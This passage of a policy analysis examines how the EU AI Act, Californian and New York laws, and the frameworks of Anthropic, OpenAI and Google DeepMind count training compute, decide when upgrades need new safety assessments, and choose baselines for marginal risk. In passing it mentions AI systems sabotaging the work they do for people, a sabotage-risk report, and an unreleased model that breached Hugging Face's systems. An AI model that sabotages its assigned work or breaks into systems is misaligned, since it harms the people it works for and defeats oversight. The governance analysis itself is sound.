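| Pre-training | 2.0 | – | – |
| Post-training | 0.5 | A | 2.5 |
| Further training of A | 0.7 | B | 3.2 |
| Distillation from B | 0.6 | C | 0.6 |
| **Sum** | **3.8** | | **6.3** |

The developer used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the three models' totals add up to 6.3 × 10²⁵ because the 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in A's total is also counted in B's. Adding up the runs, counting each once, therefore measures a company's compute use better than adding up its models' totals. Even that sum would leave out the experiments and evaluations that the EU rule excludes, so a ceiling on all of a company's training-related compute would need separate records of them.

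The EU definition removes the double counting between A and B because it treats them as one model, with 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 30 per cent margin on that figure is 0.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the compute used to upgrade A to B. A total accurate enough to show that a model exceeds the threshold may therefore be too rough to show how much compute a particular release added.

The guidelines are less clear about lineages that branch. If a developer makes a law model and a medical model from one pre-training run, the two share a lifecycle, but neither benefits from the other's later training. Adding both branches gives the total compute the developer used on the lineage. Adding only the runs that led to one version gives a better indication of that version's abilities.

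Model C's total is only 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold, although C may have learned much of what B can do. That total must include the compute B used to generate unpublished training data, but not the 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train B. Including B's total would raise C's to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would better reflect where C's abilities came from. But the three models' totals would then add up to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with some compute counted more than once. No single way of counting gives both a good guide to each model and totals that can be added.

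It is also uncertain whether C is a separate model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends, and they count later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a regulator could argue that C is another version of B. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the rules as attributing the original model's compute to a distilled one. That reading is hard to reconcile with the annex's exclusion of parent models. The lower figure would be much easier to defend if a different company had distilled B into a new model.

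The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a model with systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. Until it does, the provider is not expected to notify the Commission or carry out the extra safety duties. Distilled models may therefore reach the public before anyone has decided whether they belong in the stricter class.

### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change. If the original model had systemic risk, a company that becomes the new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for the modified model.

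The limit is relative because training a large model on the same amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed number of FLOP would treat companies that modify large models more harshly. When the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

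Suppose a company starts with a model that took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and modifies it three times, using 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time. Each modification uses 30 per cent of the original compute, so the running total reaches 60 per cent at the second and 90 per cent at the third. The company becomes a provider at the second modification if the compute is added together, but never does if each modification is counted separately, even after ten of them.

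Section 3.2 of the guidelines has no rule for adding up compute over a series of modifications. It refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, confirms the gap and advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act and the guidelines otherwise emphasise the whole lifecycle and cumulative compute. This advice is sensible because the one-third figure is only an indicator, and the Commission could still find that several smaller modifications had together caused a significant change.

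Compute is harder to total when a model passes through several companies. If three companies in turn each add 30 per cent to the compute of the version they receive, and each treats that version as the original, the final model has 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the compute of the first. The later training comes to about 120 per cent of the first model's compute, yet no company has added more than a third to the version it received. Even a rule that added up each company's own modifications would not include the combined increase, so a total for the lineage would have to count the training done by every successive owner.

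The limit can be stricter when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. In the same example, a third of the true compute is 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company's first modification, at 0.9 × 10²⁵, would be under the limit. If the company could not estimate the original compute, it would have to use the substitute limit of 0.33 × 10²⁵, which the same modification would exceed. Whether the company becomes a provider may therefore depend on what the original developer has disclosed, even if the model is the same.

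Below the limit, the original provider may remain responsible, even though it might know nothing about the modification. Orrick suggests contracts that require customers to report changes and allow audits, but notes that an open-weight developer using such terms could lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models. The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that rigid roles become counterproductive once a model is on the market, and that the law should hold everyone in the chain accountable. This argument is strong for successive modifications, since each company may know only about its own contribution.

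There is also little reason to expect one third of the compute to correspond to a particular change in ability. Under the scaling formula of Ho and colleagues, a third more compute with the same training method adds about 0.05 units of capability, or roughly one month of progress among the best models. A new method can add much more, as when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1. A company could also use a small amount of compute to teach a model one dangerous skill. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the limit as mainly a rule for the future.

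Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing how the models behave instead. Testers could compare the original and modified models' abilities across several fields, or their answers to individual questions. Where that costs too much, they could predict the change from the amount of fine-tuning, compute or data, after checking that these measures do predict it. This approach would deal better than the one-third rule with modifications that use little compute but have significant effects. Someone would still have to choose the cut-off, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

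### Why the class changes while the number stays fixed

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. But the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for presuming these capabilities stays the same until the Commission amends it. A model can be trained with far more compute than the threshold and still be much less capable than the most advanced models.

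A provider in that position may ask the Commission to remove its model from the class. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and comply with the extra duties while the Commission decides. The extra duties end if the request succeeds. Evidence of safeguards is not enough, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still has the risk they are meant to control.

This makes the class unsuitable as a fixed limit on capability. A model that can help with half the steps of a dangerous procedure may no longer count as one of the most advanced if its competitors improve enough, even though it can still help with the same steps.

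Another study for the EU, part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a way to identify the leading models directly. It statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a few underlying measures of ability. A distilled model with high scores would stand out despite its low compute. But like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the method could miss a specialist model.

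There is also pressure to change the fixed threshold because so many models are passing it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would keep the class small, but it would also remove the presumption from A and B in the example above, even though neither model would have become less capable.

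### How California and New York count

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's 10²⁵. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. This is close to the EU's cumulative compute, but the California law has no annex on how to count synthetic data, merged weights or failed experiments.

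California and the EU also differ in how they treat companies that modify someone else's model. To be a "frontier developer" in California, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that adds 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to a competitor's model of 2.0 × 10²⁶ would remain outside the definition. In the EU, that modification would normally make the company a provider, because it uses 45 per cent of the original model's compute.

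New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but required a compute cost of more than $100 million as well. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. In a lineage ten times the size of the earlier example, C would have 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, below California's threshold. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used above, C would cost about $83 million, so the New York bill would have covered it under the distillation rule.

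The 2025 bill also added up spending across models. It applied to any "large developer" that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The total determined which companies the law covered and didn't limit their spending, but it shows that legislators can write a company-wide total into legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The final New York law has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's and defines large developers by annual revenue above $500 million instead of total compute spending. The distillation rule in the 2025 bill is therefore better evidence of what lawmakers can draft than of what New York now requires.

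### Is compute a good enough proxy?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as a first filter because more compute generally goes with greater capability and risk. Developers can also measure compute early, whereas capability tests require a model that already exists, and outsiders can in principle verify it. The Commission adds that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Both sources treat this number as a way to identify models that deserve closer examination, not as a measurement of danger.

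The evidence supports using compute as an initial filter for choosing which models to test better than it supports using compute to rank individual models, because new training methods and distillation weaken the link between compute and capability. Careful testing can correct many of the filter's errors, but a model that the filter misses may never be tested.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways a capable model could stay below a threshold: fine-tuning, reusing an earlier model through distillation and related methods, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute when the model answers. The EU guidelines, published five months later, address some of these. A provider must count its own fine-tuning and, if it builds a larger model from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights. Distillation remains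 a large gap because the compute used to train the parent model does not count.

The rules also largely exclude compute used to answer questions, unless a developer uses the answers for training. GPT-5 solved many more mathematics problems when it was run repeatedly with no additional training, a gain that cannot show up in a total of training compute. Adding the compute of every answer to the model's total would be a poor fix, since a model would seem more capable just because more people used it. A regulator could instead test each model with a generous amount of compute for answering and record the result separately.

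Verification is also difficult. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses the problems of checking both declared and undeclared runs. The abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also notes that compute is difficult to estimate for complex model designs and that standard methods are needed. An inspector with access to a company's records could check a declared run against the number of chips used and the hours they ran. An undeclared run leaves no report to check, and the total for the lineage would be too low by the full compute of every run the inspector missed.

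## When do many small upgrades trigger a new safety assessment?

A developer can be sure of catching a series of small upgrades only if it compares each new model with the last one it assessed in full. If it compares each model only with the previous release, the upgrades can add up to any amount without triggering a full assessment. The first company policies set numerical thresholds for a new assessment, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had dropped their thresholds and relied more on regular reviews and their own staff's judgement.

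### The first triggers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

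Anthropic paired the 4x interval with a safety margin of 6x, meaning that the tests should give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. The interval has to be smaller than the margin, or a model could pass one test and already be dangerous by the next. Suppose danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests give a warning from 10 units upwards. A model with 9.9 units passes. With a 4x interval, the next test comes at 39.6 units and gives a warning in time. If Anthropic tested only after every 8x increase, the next test would come at about 79 units, when the model was already dangerous.

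OpenAI set a smaller multiple in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. It promised to evaluate its leading models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would fine-tune the models for dangerous abilities, then test them with and without safeguards. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

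### Five upgrades of 1.9x

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model, then upgrades it five times, multiplying its effective compute by 1.9 each time. The last column shows the count under a rule that requires a new full assessment at 4x.

| Upgrade | Increase over previous release | Increase over starting model | Increase over last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9x | 1.9x | 1.9x |
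| 2 | 1.9x | 3.6x | 3.6x |
| 3 | 1.9x | 6.9x | 6.9x (full assessment) |
| 4 | 1.9x | 13.0x | 1.9x |
| 5 | 1.9x | 24.8x | 3.6x |

A threshold of 2x effective compute, measured from the previous release, never triggers a new safety assessment, even though the fifth upgrade has nearly 25 times the effective compute of the starting model. A 4x threshold measured from the last fully assessed model triggers an assessment at the third upgrade, which then becomes the new baseline.

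The larger multiple gives tighter control because it is measured from the last assessed model. When a trigger is set at T times the previous release, n upgrades that each stay just below T can multiply effective compute by almost Tⁿ, which has no upper limit as n grows. If the trigger is T times the last assessed model, no release can reach that level without an assessment, however many small steps the developer takes. Even a 1.1x trigger measured from the previous release would miss 38 upgrades of 1.09x, which together multiply effective compute by about 26, while a 10x trigger measured from the last assessed model would require an assessment at the fourth upgrade in the table.

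The multiple still determines how much growth goes untested. The third upgrade, at 6.9x, exceeds Anthropic's original 6x margin, so the upgraded model could already be dangerous if the starting model only just passed its tests. Anthropic's promise to test during training runs dealt with that problem, because the test would come at 4x, partway through the third upgrade.

Five such upgrades, which total 25x, are plausible. The scaling formula of Ho and colleagues equates a 25x increase with about a year of progress among the best models. Anthropic's current policy uses 9x a year as an illustrative growth rate, and at that rate the five upgrades would take about a year and a half.

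Anthropic's 2023 rule set regular intervals, which implies counting from the last test. OpenAI's wording is less clear about where the count starts. If it restarted with every training run, none of five successive 1.9x runs would reach 2x. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later set the clearest rule. It required staff to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard with either a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. The policy required no further testing for a model below both thresholds.

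The same policy let the official in charge shorten the interval. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the official could limit further training to less than 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. This is sensible, since a model that close to the threshold could cross it before a fixed interval ended.

A 4x increase is hard to measure. Anthropic planned to track performance on data from relevant fields, such as coding and science, and to estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. It called the method an open research question. If the developer in the table measures the fifth upgrade at 3.6x, but that figure is a tenth below the true increase, the model has already reached 4x.

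### Why Anthropic also counted months

Anthropic tracked effective compute during pre-training, a measure that leaves out much of the capability a model can gain afterwards from fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools. It had no measure of the combined effect of these later improvements, so it tracked calendar time instead.

In October 2024 the company lengthened that interval from three months to six. Its teams had found that the three-month schedule made them put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and left too little time to improve their methods. Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of policy changes that the last round under the old schedule finished three days late. Some tests also lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the risk from these gaps was low.

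*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a dispute over that judgement. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but argued that the models were still too far from the thresholds for this to matter. That defence was reasonable in 2024, but it weakens with every upgrade because the same testing error is a larger share of the remaining margin.

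A critic in the same discussion objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and wanted a full assessment at least every six months. The Anthropic employee replied that they did not understand the objection. How much the two policies differ in practice depends on how often the company checks.

A developer can't avoid a calendar trigger by dividing an upgrade into smaller ones, but a calendar trigger allows more growth between assessments when progress speeds up. At 9x a year, a six-month interval allows a 3x increase. If the pace doubles, so that two years' growth (81x) happens in one, the same interval allows 9x. A developer therefore also needs a trigger based on measured change.

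### What replaced the numbers

Anthropic removed the 4x and six-month triggers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers the company's models together. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, it must publish within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose far greater risks from automated research or from high-stakes misalignment (roughly, an AI system sabotaging the work it does for people).

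The policy has no number for "significantly", and its reference point can move. The earlier public analysis may be a Risk Report or a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. If each of the five 1.9x upgrades came with a system card that analysed its risks, the reference point would move up each time, and perhaps none of the five would count as significantly more capable than its predecessor. This matters mainly if some system cards are superficial, because a superficial card moves the reference point as far as a thorough one. The regular Risk Reports reduce the problem, because they are due even if no single upgrade counts as significant.

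*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defends the rewrite as a whole. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It also thinks that whether the change does any good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a new or updated model if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Each threshold is a fixed level of ability, so small upgrades don't shift it. The weakness is that capability can grow between thresholds. Once OpenAI has safeguards for its "High" level in cybersecurity, upgrades can accumulate until one of them might reach "Critical". OpenAI uses automated tests to monitor models between thresholds because, according to its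 *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

OpenAI began changing this system after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that models were by then approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

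That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's new procedure. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its 2025 framework. All five upgrades would be reviewed if each went through these stages as a new model, but an update to a model that is already public would be reviewed only if a rule required it.

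Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the threshold is set by a particular model, the rule still applies after later upgrades, however small they are.

Google DeepMind has also moved away from multiples. Its September 2025 framework calls for a further assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

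### Europe's two levels of assessment

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, combines frequent light tests with occasional full assessments. Measure 1.2 requires providers to run the lighter tests, which can be automated, throughout a model's life. Providers choose the trigger points, which can be based on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development, or how widely the model is available. The code doesn't specify a multiple of compute or a time interval. If the light tests or incident reports give cause for concern, the provider must investigate further.

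A provider must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again under the conditions in Measure 7.6. Under that measure, the provider must update its Model Report, which explains to the European Commission's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The cause could be further post-training, new tools, more compute for answering, a serious incident or better testing methods. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model by the provider, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

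The code compares each upgrade with a written argument that the model is safe, which works well against small steps. Suppose a provider argued that its model was safe because the model could not complete a certain step in making a pathogen. The first upgrade that can complete the step undermines the argument, even if it is only slightly better than the upgrade before. The code works less well if the original argument was vague, because it is hard to tell when an upgrade has undermined it. The provider also makes the first judgement about what is "material".

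The code also requires a new assessment every six months for a provider's most capable models, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. A model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one is exempt from both this requirement and independent outside evaluation. To qualify, it must score no higher than the earlier model on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must foresee no new way for it to cause harm. The earlier model must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared.

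This relief saves work on models that add nothing new, but providers may also disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If model B qualifies by comparison with model A and then completes its own assessment, B appears to be eligible as the reference for model C. Minor increases could then build up, much like the five upgrades, unless the AI Office insists on comparing C with A.

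OpenAI handles such legal duties in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own chapter on model reporting.

### Three updates that relied on earlier assessments

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after it had fully assessed Claude Opus 4. Its addendum to the Opus 4 system card explained that the new model met neither trigger, because it was less than 4x ahead of Opus 4 in effective compute and had accumulated less than six months of fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore didn't have to test further, but voluntarily ran automated tests. Under the 2025 rule, Opus 4 remained the reference point, so the gain from Opus 4.1 would still count when Anthropic considered the next model.

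OpenAI had a different reason for carrying over an assessment when it released o3-pro in June 2025. It referred users to the system card for o3 because both products used the same underlying model. But o3-pro uses more compute on each answer, which can raise performance without further training. The gain was probably small, since the two were less than half a point apart on Epoch AI's index. Even so, identical weights alone did not justify relying on the old assessment, and the EU code treats extra compute for answering as a possible reason for a new one.

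The release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 caused more open disagreement. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replied that the model's better performance made a safety report more important. OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 was less intelligent than o3, which it had already assessed. This answer is reasonable if o3's assessment was thorough and GPT-4.1 was weaker in every dangerous field. But an overall comparison can't establish the second condition, because a model that is weaker on average may be stronger in one field.

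### One report on many models

Even a thorough assessment of every new release doesn't show the combined risk from all the models in use. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer because each one covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, plus any internal model whose risks go far beyond those in earlier reports. For each threat, such as biological weapons, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

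A periodic report can therefore catch risks that accumulate across models even when each model passes. But Anthropic's policy gives no method for combining the risks of several models and sets no limit on the combined risk. The company expects to analyse similar models as a group, which avoids repetition but could make it harder to tell whether the newest model adds to the risk or replaces an older model's share of it. Anthropic considers other developers' models mainly when it relies on a comparison with them to justify going ahead.

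Risk Reports also come out less often than new models. At the recent rate of turnover, between two and four leading models may be released and replaced from one report to the next. The policy partly addresses this by requiring reports to look back at important decisions to use models internally that no report would otherwise cover. But a public model that Anthropic releases and withdraws between two coverage dates doesn't have to appear in any Risk Report.

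Outside reviewers do not necessarily check the combined assessment. Anthropic must commission an external review if a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request one. In other cases, Anthropic has promised only to work towards regular outside review.

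An assessment before release lets the developer hold a model back, whereas a periodic report may come months after the public has started using the model. If Anthropic published only the periodic reports, it would learn about some combined risks too late to prevent them.

### Thresholds for a whole series

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on the pace of progress across many models. It would be crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be crossed if AI progress became twice as fast, automation was plausibly the main cause, and further acceleration was likely.

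"Twice as fast" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the normal pace. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, or 9x in effective compute. A year at double the pace brings 9 × 9, or 81x. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

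Several modest upgrades can together cross this threshold. At the rates in the illustration, five upgrades of 1.9x would normally take about 17.5 months. If they took less than nine months, the pace would have doubled.

But a limit on the pace of progress does not limit total progress. At a steady 9x a year, effective compute grows 729x in three years without the pace ever doubling. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the threshold would not apply if progress stayed constant or slowed down, even if it estimated that AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but admits that this has been hard to define in measurable terms. A doubling of the pace would also be hard to observe, given the false alarms that Ho and colleagues' method raised.

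In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to be confident in such conclusions, and had to rely on more subjective judgements than it wanted. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and promised one for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Because the comparison was always with Opus 4.5, a series of small improvements would still trigger a report once they added up to a clear advance over that model.

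OpenAI has proposed fixed thresholds for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each in a series of capability thresholds. It would base these partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average prediction loss per token)

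A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens, and a lower score is better. On a common scale like this, five small steps would have the same consequences as one large step to the same score.

The idea is close to Anthropic's 2023 rule, which tracked effective compute through the same kind of prediction loss. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has two reservations about perplexity. It is hard to compare between companies, and it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's rule had the second weakness too, which is serious because training for that kind of reasoning can bring gains as large as DeepSeek's from V3 to R1. OpenAI would use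 other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to detect such gains.

### What more testing would buy

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic hoped to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month of a trigger. If the five 1.9x upgrades came out over a year, fully assessing each one at that pace would take about five months of work.

| Rule for a full assessment | Assessments over five upgrades | Largest increase released without one |
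|---|---|---|
| 2x over previous release | 0 | 24.8x |
| 10x over last assessed model | 1 | 6.9x |
| 4x over last assessed model | 1 | 3.6x |
| 2x over last assessed model | 2 | 1.9x |
| Every release | 5 | None |

The first one or two assessments close most of the gap. Going from two to five would remove only the remaining 1.9x, at more than twice the cost. Anthropic's experience with its three-month schedule also suggests that the additional assessments might be worse, because hurried testers underestimate models. OpenAI faces similar pressure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company had reportedly greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

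Continuous monitoring covers some of the time between assessments. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computation it monitors. Such a system can catch a model doing something dangerous during training, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the model.

These calculations treat equal increases as equally important, but sometimes they aren't. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had opposite results in AISI's Zero Energy simulation, although they were only about three and a half months of ordinary progress apart. At the growth rates above, that is very roughly a 1.9x to 2.5x increase, so a 4x trigger would probably not have required a full assessment of Astra if Sol had been the last model fully assessed. A developer can guard against such jumps by running a few difficult tests in the most dangerous fields on every release, and by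 ordering a full assessment as soon as a model succeeds at something the last assessed model could not do.

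## How does the choice of baseline affect the risk accepted over many releases?

If developers judge each new model against the riskiest models already available, total risk can keep rising even though every release passes the test. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the world before modern AI, shows this increase, but it may hold one company responsible for risk that its competitors created.

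### Where marginal risk came from

The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through the dispute over open-weight models. In an early policy brief, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others proposed judging open models by how much risk they add to that from closed models or older technologies. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, summarises the brief.

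*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a six-step method. The analyst names the threat, including who would attack and how, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next sets out the evidence of the risk that open models add and how easy it is to defend against that added risk, and finally states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

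Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier for non-experts to produce.

They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically, which is harder to justify now that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox.

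Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. A researcher can give one group of novices an AI model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a task. The comparison works even if nobody knows how many people want to carry out an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the method as a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. It also lets the analyst choose the baseline, which can be the present state of the world or a hypothetical one. The present is a natural choice for a single release, but over a series it includes all the earlier releases.

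### Ten releases at 5 per cent each

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the two main choices pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Chen and Alaga found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and warn that post-AI baselines can lead to the kind of risk creep the Frontier Model Forum describes.

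A hypothetical series of releases shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The yearly chance of some attack is 1.00 per cent with 2023 technology. Each new model raises that chance by 5 per cent of its current level, and every developer follows a rule that no release may add more than 10 per cent.

| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Rise over post-AI baseline | Rise over pre-AI baseline |
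|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.10% | 5% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 1.16% | 5% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 5% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 1.63% | 5% | 62.9% |

All ten releases pass against the post-AI baseline, although the total risk rises by about 63 per cent. The second release fails against the pre-AI baseline. If the series continued, the chance of an attack would double by the fifteenth release. At the recent rate of one new leading model about every seven weeks, ten releases would take around 16 months.

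The growth is exponential because each 5 per cent applies to a larger amount. Raman and colleagues warn of this when developers use existing models as the baseline. Limiting the increase per release in percentage points makes the growth linear at most, but still does not cap the total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of points. In the series above, a limit of 0.06 points per release would stop the fifth model, which adds 0.061. But if every release added 0.05 points, all ten would comply and the chance would still reach 1.50 per cent.

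### Which companies compare themselves with competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for GovAI, reviewed the safety policies that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Role of other models in its policy as of October 2025 |
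|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Might adjust its safeguards if another developer reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust its security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
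| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the harmful scenario would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The comparison could weaken the protections around a dangerous model at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and could affect whether Meta, Microsoft and possibly Amazon count a model as dangerous. A company can also use different baselines at different stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to measure a model's risk before safeguards, and considered competitors only when deciding which safeguards to require.

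Under Meta's test, if two companies each have a model that can enable the same attack, neither model counts as critical, because the attack would still be possible without it. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to an argument that asbestos mine owners could make. If a worker develops cancer after working at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause it, each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, and AI companies might face similar claims.

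Anthropic's justification was that its own contribution to the risk would be small if another developer had already passed the threshold unprotected. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI argued that a careless competitor would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It set four conditions for lowering them:

- It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done.
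- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's, and it must share information to support that claim.

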